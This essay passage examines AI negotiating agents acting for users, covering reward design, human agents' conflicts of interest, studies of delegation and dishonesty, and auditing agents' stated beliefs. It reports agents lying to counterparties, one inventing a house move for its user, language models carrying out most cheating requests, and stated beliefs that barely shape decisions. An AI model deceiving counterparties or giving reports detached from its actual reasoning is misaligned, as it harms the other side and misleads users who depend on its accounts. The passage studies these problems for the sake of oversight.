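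Under the reward that Liu, Chen and colleagues used for their cologne buyer, holding out scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 on average and settling scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so training would favor holding out. In an example with invented amounts, the owner's accounts look different.

| Average per negotiation | Hold out | Settle sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Saving compared with the budget | $120 | $95 |
| Food that spoils if there is no deal ($200) | −$50 | −$10 |
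| Dearer repairs later from an annoyed supplier | −$20 | $0 |
| Higher quotes from other suppliers who hear about it | −$10 | $0 |
| Total | $40 | $85 |

The reward covers only the top row of the table. The table also omits the owner's possible objection to anyone lying in her name. She might accept a lie if it saved enough money, but she might equally rule out lying whatever the saving, just as she rules out going over budget.

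Developers could add much of this to the reward if they knew it. Liu, Chen and colleagues scored a failed negotiation at 0, while Tabacof and Joglekar scored it at −0.3, below the worst possible contract. Neither figure came from a user. For the café, a failed purchase costs $200, as much as the whole surplus, so it should score −1. Holding out would then average 0.35 and settling 0.425, so training would favor settling. For someone replacing a refrigerator that still works, 0 would be about right. The agent therefore has to learn from each user how bad a failed negotiation would be, just as it learns the budget.

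Reputation is harder to include in an agent's score because it builds up over many negotiations. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, published in April 2026, reports that language-model agents closed this gap when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. If the same happens in bargaining, counterparties will cooperate less with a selfish agent once they know it is selfish, and a score for a single sale won't include this loss.

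### Human agents have interests of their own

Without a software agent, most people would bargain for themselves or hire someone who has their own financial interests. Sceptics instead compare software with a perfect representative.

Suppose an estate agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price, and two more weeks of work would raise the price of a client's house by $10,000. The agent would earn an extra $150 for those two weeks, so she has a reason to persuade the client to accept the lower offer now. If she were selling her own house, she would get the whole $10,000.

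*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of other people's. After allowing for the differences recorded in the data, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

This well-known finding may be wrong. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, found a similar gap of 3 to 4 per cent in Phoenix and Atlanta, but it disappeared when they accounted for the wording of the listings. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the earlier studies had left out important information about the houses. For example, if agents' own homes more often had new kitchens,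 and only the advertisements mentioned them, the older method would have attributed the kitchens' effect on price to disloyalty.

Estate agents still have an incentive to sell too soon, though it is now less clear how often they act on it. Financially, a program whose score rises by a cent for every cent it saves its user is better aligned with that user's interest than an agent who keeps 1.5 per cent. This is true only if the supplier doesn't also build its own interests into the score, such as a commission from sellers. A human agent has other advantages, such as knowing what it means for the price when a client mentions in passing that she has to move before September.

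### Sending someone tougher than oneself

An agent can be perfectly loyal to its principal without having the same preferences. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom to concede. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student, then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

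A buyer who would pay up to $2.00 for rice could send an agent that cannot pay more than $1.40 and cannot ask the buyer to raise that limit. If the seller would accept $1.00, an even split now gives a price of $1.20 instead of $1.50. A false claim to have found a cheaper shop would also lower the price, but this agent is telling the truth when it says that $1.40 is its limit. However, the limit also prevents some worthwhile deals. If the seller's minimum is $1.50, the buyer and seller miss out on a combined gain of 50 cents.

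Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out when company owners gain by giving their managers a goal other than profit. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and each owner tells a manager to maximise

*α* × profit + (1 − *α*) × sales revenue,

which is the same as revenue − *α* × cost. The owner cares only about profit but may choose any *α*. An *α* below 1 makes the manager act as if production were cheaper than it is, and so produce more.

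Suppose the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make, and each unit costs $40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 20 units, the price is $60, and each firm earns $400. Now one owner sets *α* at 0.625. Her manager treats a unit as costing $25 and makes 30. The rival manager, who knows this, cuts back to 15 units to stop the price from falling further. The price is now $55. The rival firm earns $225, and the first firm earns $450, which is $50 more than it earned when its manager maximised profit.

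The rival owner can do the same. When both choose their best *α*, which is 0.7, each firm makes 24 units and earns only $288. The direction of the distortion depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd show that when firms sell differing products and compete on price, owners do better with managers who hold back sales, because this encourages the rival to raise its price too.

So an agent can serve its user even when its goal differs from the user's wishes. But in these models the principal chooses the difference for her own benefit, and the other side knows about it. The cologne buyer's toughness came from its training, and nobody chose it with a particular user in mind. A seller who can't see an agent's training or prompt also has little reason to believe that the agent's limit is fixed. Both sides may then end up using stubborn agents that fail to reach a deal.

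### What people ask their agents to do

Users' wishes are less fixed than a reward formula implies, and they can change when an agent bargains for them. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) describes four experiments comparing people who acted directly with people who instructed a simple computer agent. The agent had almost no freedom and did what its user specified.

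In one game, a player offers another player a share of 20 lottery tickets, which the other can accept or reject. People offered 6.4 tickets on average when they played directly and 7.2 when they programmed an agent. When people were offered 2 or 3 tickets, 62 per cent accepted when they played directly, but only 39 per cent told their agents to accept.

De Melo and colleagues suggest that people lean on general rules of fairness when they have to plan for every possible offer. A third experiment supports this, because people who had no agent but had to decide in advance were as strict as those who programmed one.

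The researchers then had 96 people sell a consignment of mobile phones to a stingy buyer, bargaining over price, warranty and financing. The buyer's best offer was worth 140 of a possible 760 points. Without a deal, the seller earned no lottery tickets. Of the people who bargained directly, 44 per cent reached an agreement, compared with 23 per cent of those whose agents bargained for them as instructed.

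It is hard to say which group got what it wanted. Someone who decides in advance to refuse insulting offers may be relieved that the agent refused them, or may wish it had called first. A faithful agent could defensibly follow either the instruction its user thought through beforehand or the choice the user would have made during the negotiation.

People who want a fair division can also want an agent that bluffs. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) asked people which of 17 tactics they would authorise, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The tactics included withholding, such as hiding one's real bottom line, and misrepresentation, such as exaggerating one's alternatives. Before negotiating, people rated withholding at 5.2 on average and misrepresentation at somewhat under 4.

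Participants then bargained with a program for ten minutes. Willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale among those who faced a tough program, and barely changed among those who faced a fair one. The tough program made greedy opening offers but never lied, so people were not simply responding to being lied to. The rise was modest, but it came from a single short negotiation.

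*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) reports later studies in which inexperienced negotiators were more comfortable with deception when an agent would do it for them, while experienced negotiators accepted it either way. This need not contradict the finding that agents make people fairer, because De Melo and colleagues measured how people divided the prize, while Mell and colleagues measured which methods people would permit.

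The form of the instructions also matters. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people privately watch ten rolls of a die and report the results. People earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a six always paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

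| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone who cheats by writing rules has to state that a two should be reported as a six. Someone using the dial can set it towards profit and let the machine produce the false reports. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same percentages. Part of the last drop may come from the dial's seven positions, because someone who moved it slightly away from accuracy probably counted as a partial cheat.

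"Get me the best price" is more like the dial than the written rule, because a user who says this to an agent trained only on money can profit from false claims without asking for one. Here the hidden tactics harm the counterparty, and it may suit the user well that they are hidden, whereas in the sceptical argument they harm the user.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines more often than human agents. The human agents often refused requests to cheat outright, although they were paid to comply. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. All four models are now old. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions, reduced cheating most. By analogy, an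 instruction such as "never mention a rival quote that we don't have" would probably work better than a reminder to be fair.

### Loyalty and honesty

An agent can be loyal to its user or honest with others without being both. The cologne buyer lied to the seller, but it was loyal if its user would have approved. A buyer that tells the seller its whole budget is honest but disloyal. The agent in Anthropic's market that invented a house move for its user was neither honest nor loyal, since she hadn't asked for the story and gained nothing from it. An agent can be both if it declines to reveal its limit and says nothing false.

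The user can settle some of this by marking, before a negotiation, which of the 17 tactics the agent may use. Most people would probably be more willing to let it stay silent than lie. But their answers might depend on how their last negotiation went, and a supplier could push new users towards allowing deception by having them practice against a tough opponent.

Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Mell and colleagues recommend agents that become more deceptive when the other side bargains hard, because users may be dissatisfied with anything less. That prediction about users is reasonable, but it gives the counterparty no reason to accept being deceived. Penalising dishonesty in training would protect the counterparty even when the user would prefer an agent trained without the penalty.

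### What a user can check

A user can have some grounds for trusting an agent without seeing its tactics. Testers who set both sides' limits can measure how much of the surplus an agent wins, how often it loses a deal and how often it states a false limit. They can test it against unfamiliar counterparties and against one trained to exploit it. Such tests showed that the small seller had improved against one buyer but not another. The results are only averages, though, and don't show how well an agent represents the café owner in a negotiation over one compressor.

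A hard price limit requires the least trust in the agent. If software blocks every offer above $500, the agent cannot overspend, whatever it has learned or whatever the supplier tells it. Such a limit is needed because the cologne buyer often overspent before its training. But the limit can't prevent a bad bargain below $500. The agent could still pay $499 for a compressor that it could have bought for less, and it could lie throughout the negotiation.

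Check-ins would have caught the second snowboard in Anthropic's market, but not the underpriced bicycle. The best time for an agent to check in may be just before it walks away from a deal. If the café's agent held out for $340, failed, and then asked the owner whether to take the part for $400, she would say yes. If the supplier still agreed, her average saving would rise from $120 to $145, and no food would spoil. The mobile phone sellers might also have wanted a chance to reconsider.

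Evidence for check-ins is limited, because Anthropic's first market deliberately ran without them and the other experiments didn't compare agents with and without them. Check-ins also undo the advantage that Schelling described, because a supplier who knows that the agent can phone the owner has a reason to wait for the call.

A user who reads a log of every message and offer can spot her agent's false claims about her own situation, such as an invented rival quote or an understated budget. She usually can't tell whether the supplier's claims were true, or whether a different opening offer would have worked better. Few people will read long transcripts, and language models don't check them reliably, since those that judged the Edinburgh conversations disagreed widely about what was a lie. Comparing a stated limit with the real one is much easier, and software could do it before sending the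 message.

Separating strategy from wording makes the log shorter and clearer. With He and colleagues' 2018 design, an owner could read a list of ten moves such as propose(price=15) in a few seconds, and a developer could remove "cite a rival offer" from the moves available to the agent. The design controls which moves the agent makes, but the component that writes the sentences could still add a false detail. He and colleagues didn't test whether the separation keeps an agent honest.

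### Models that state their beliefs

A log of an agent's moves doesn't show why it made them. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, describes an agent's policy as both working out what kind of counterparty it faces and choosing an action. A poor result can come from either step, and an ordinary language model doesn't record the two separately.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, tried to make the first job visible. They used recorded negotiations in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three goods, which are worth 5, 4 and 3 points a package in that order, so there are six possible rankings. The researchers first built a system with separate parts, which they call the teacher. A language model scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, and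 the system updates its beliefs by the rule

new probability of a ranking ∝ fit with the conversation × old probability.

All six rankings start at one in six. If the conversation fits one of them three times as well as each of the others, its probability rises to 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Another part then lists every possible division of the goods and scores each one as

own points + *λ* × expected points for the other side.

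Cui and Lin set *λ* at 1, so the teacher gives up a point whenever the other camper's expected gain is more than a point. Suppose a package of firewood is worth 3 points to the teacher, which estimates a 70 per cent chance that it is worth 5 to the other camper and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 3. The expected value to the other camper is 4.4, so the teacher would hand the package over. With *λ* at 0.5 the teacher would keep it, because half of 4.4 is less than 3. Few users would want an agent that values a stranger's points as much as their own, but here they could at least find *λ* and change it.

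Cui and Lin then trained a single model with 8 billion parameters, the student, to imitate the teacher. Before each message, the student writes down its probabilities for the six rankings. They graded these with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Giving every ranking an equal chance scores 0.139. Across 1,054 turns from 150 conversations, the teacher scored 0.085 and the student 0.114. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored 0.194, worse than giving every ranking an equal chance, when the researchers worked out its beliefs by asking it five times.

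The student's stated beliefs were therefore informative, but they had little effect on its actions. When Cui and Lin replaced them with the correct ranking, stated with certainty, and let the model continue, its action changed on 1.5 per cent of turns. When they inserted a false ranking instead, it changed on 1.8 per cent, or about 19 turns. Low rates are partly to be expected, since most turns were just conversation and only 181 involved an offer or a decision. But even if all 19 or so changes had fallen among those 181 turns, the false ranking would have altered only about one in ten of them.

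In 105 of the 181 cases, the student's decision differed from the one the teacher's scoring rule recommends given the student's stated beliefs. In 67 of those 105, the ranking it favored was correct. A version that stated no beliefs decided slightly more like the people in the recordings.

The larger model's offers matched its own apparent beliefs only 31 per cent of the time. But Cui and Lin counted a match only when the offer maximised the two sides' combined points, so even a model that understood the other camper perfectly would often have failed the test if it bargained for itself.

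In the teacher, by contrast, the beliefs feed directly into the choice of offer, so reading them shows part of what caused it. A user should therefore prefer an agent built from separate parts to one that only writes an explanation beside its decision. If the supplier offers only the second kind, an easy way to test the explanation is to overwrite it and see whether the decision changes.

Stated beliefs could also help a user check what the agent reports about the other side, which is the hardest thing for her to verify. Suppose the café's agent buys the compressor for $400 and tells the owner that the supplier would go no lower. If the agent's log records an 80 per cent chance that the supplier would have taken $350, she has a reason to question the report. With an agent like the student, though, that estimate might have played no part in the decision to stop at $400.
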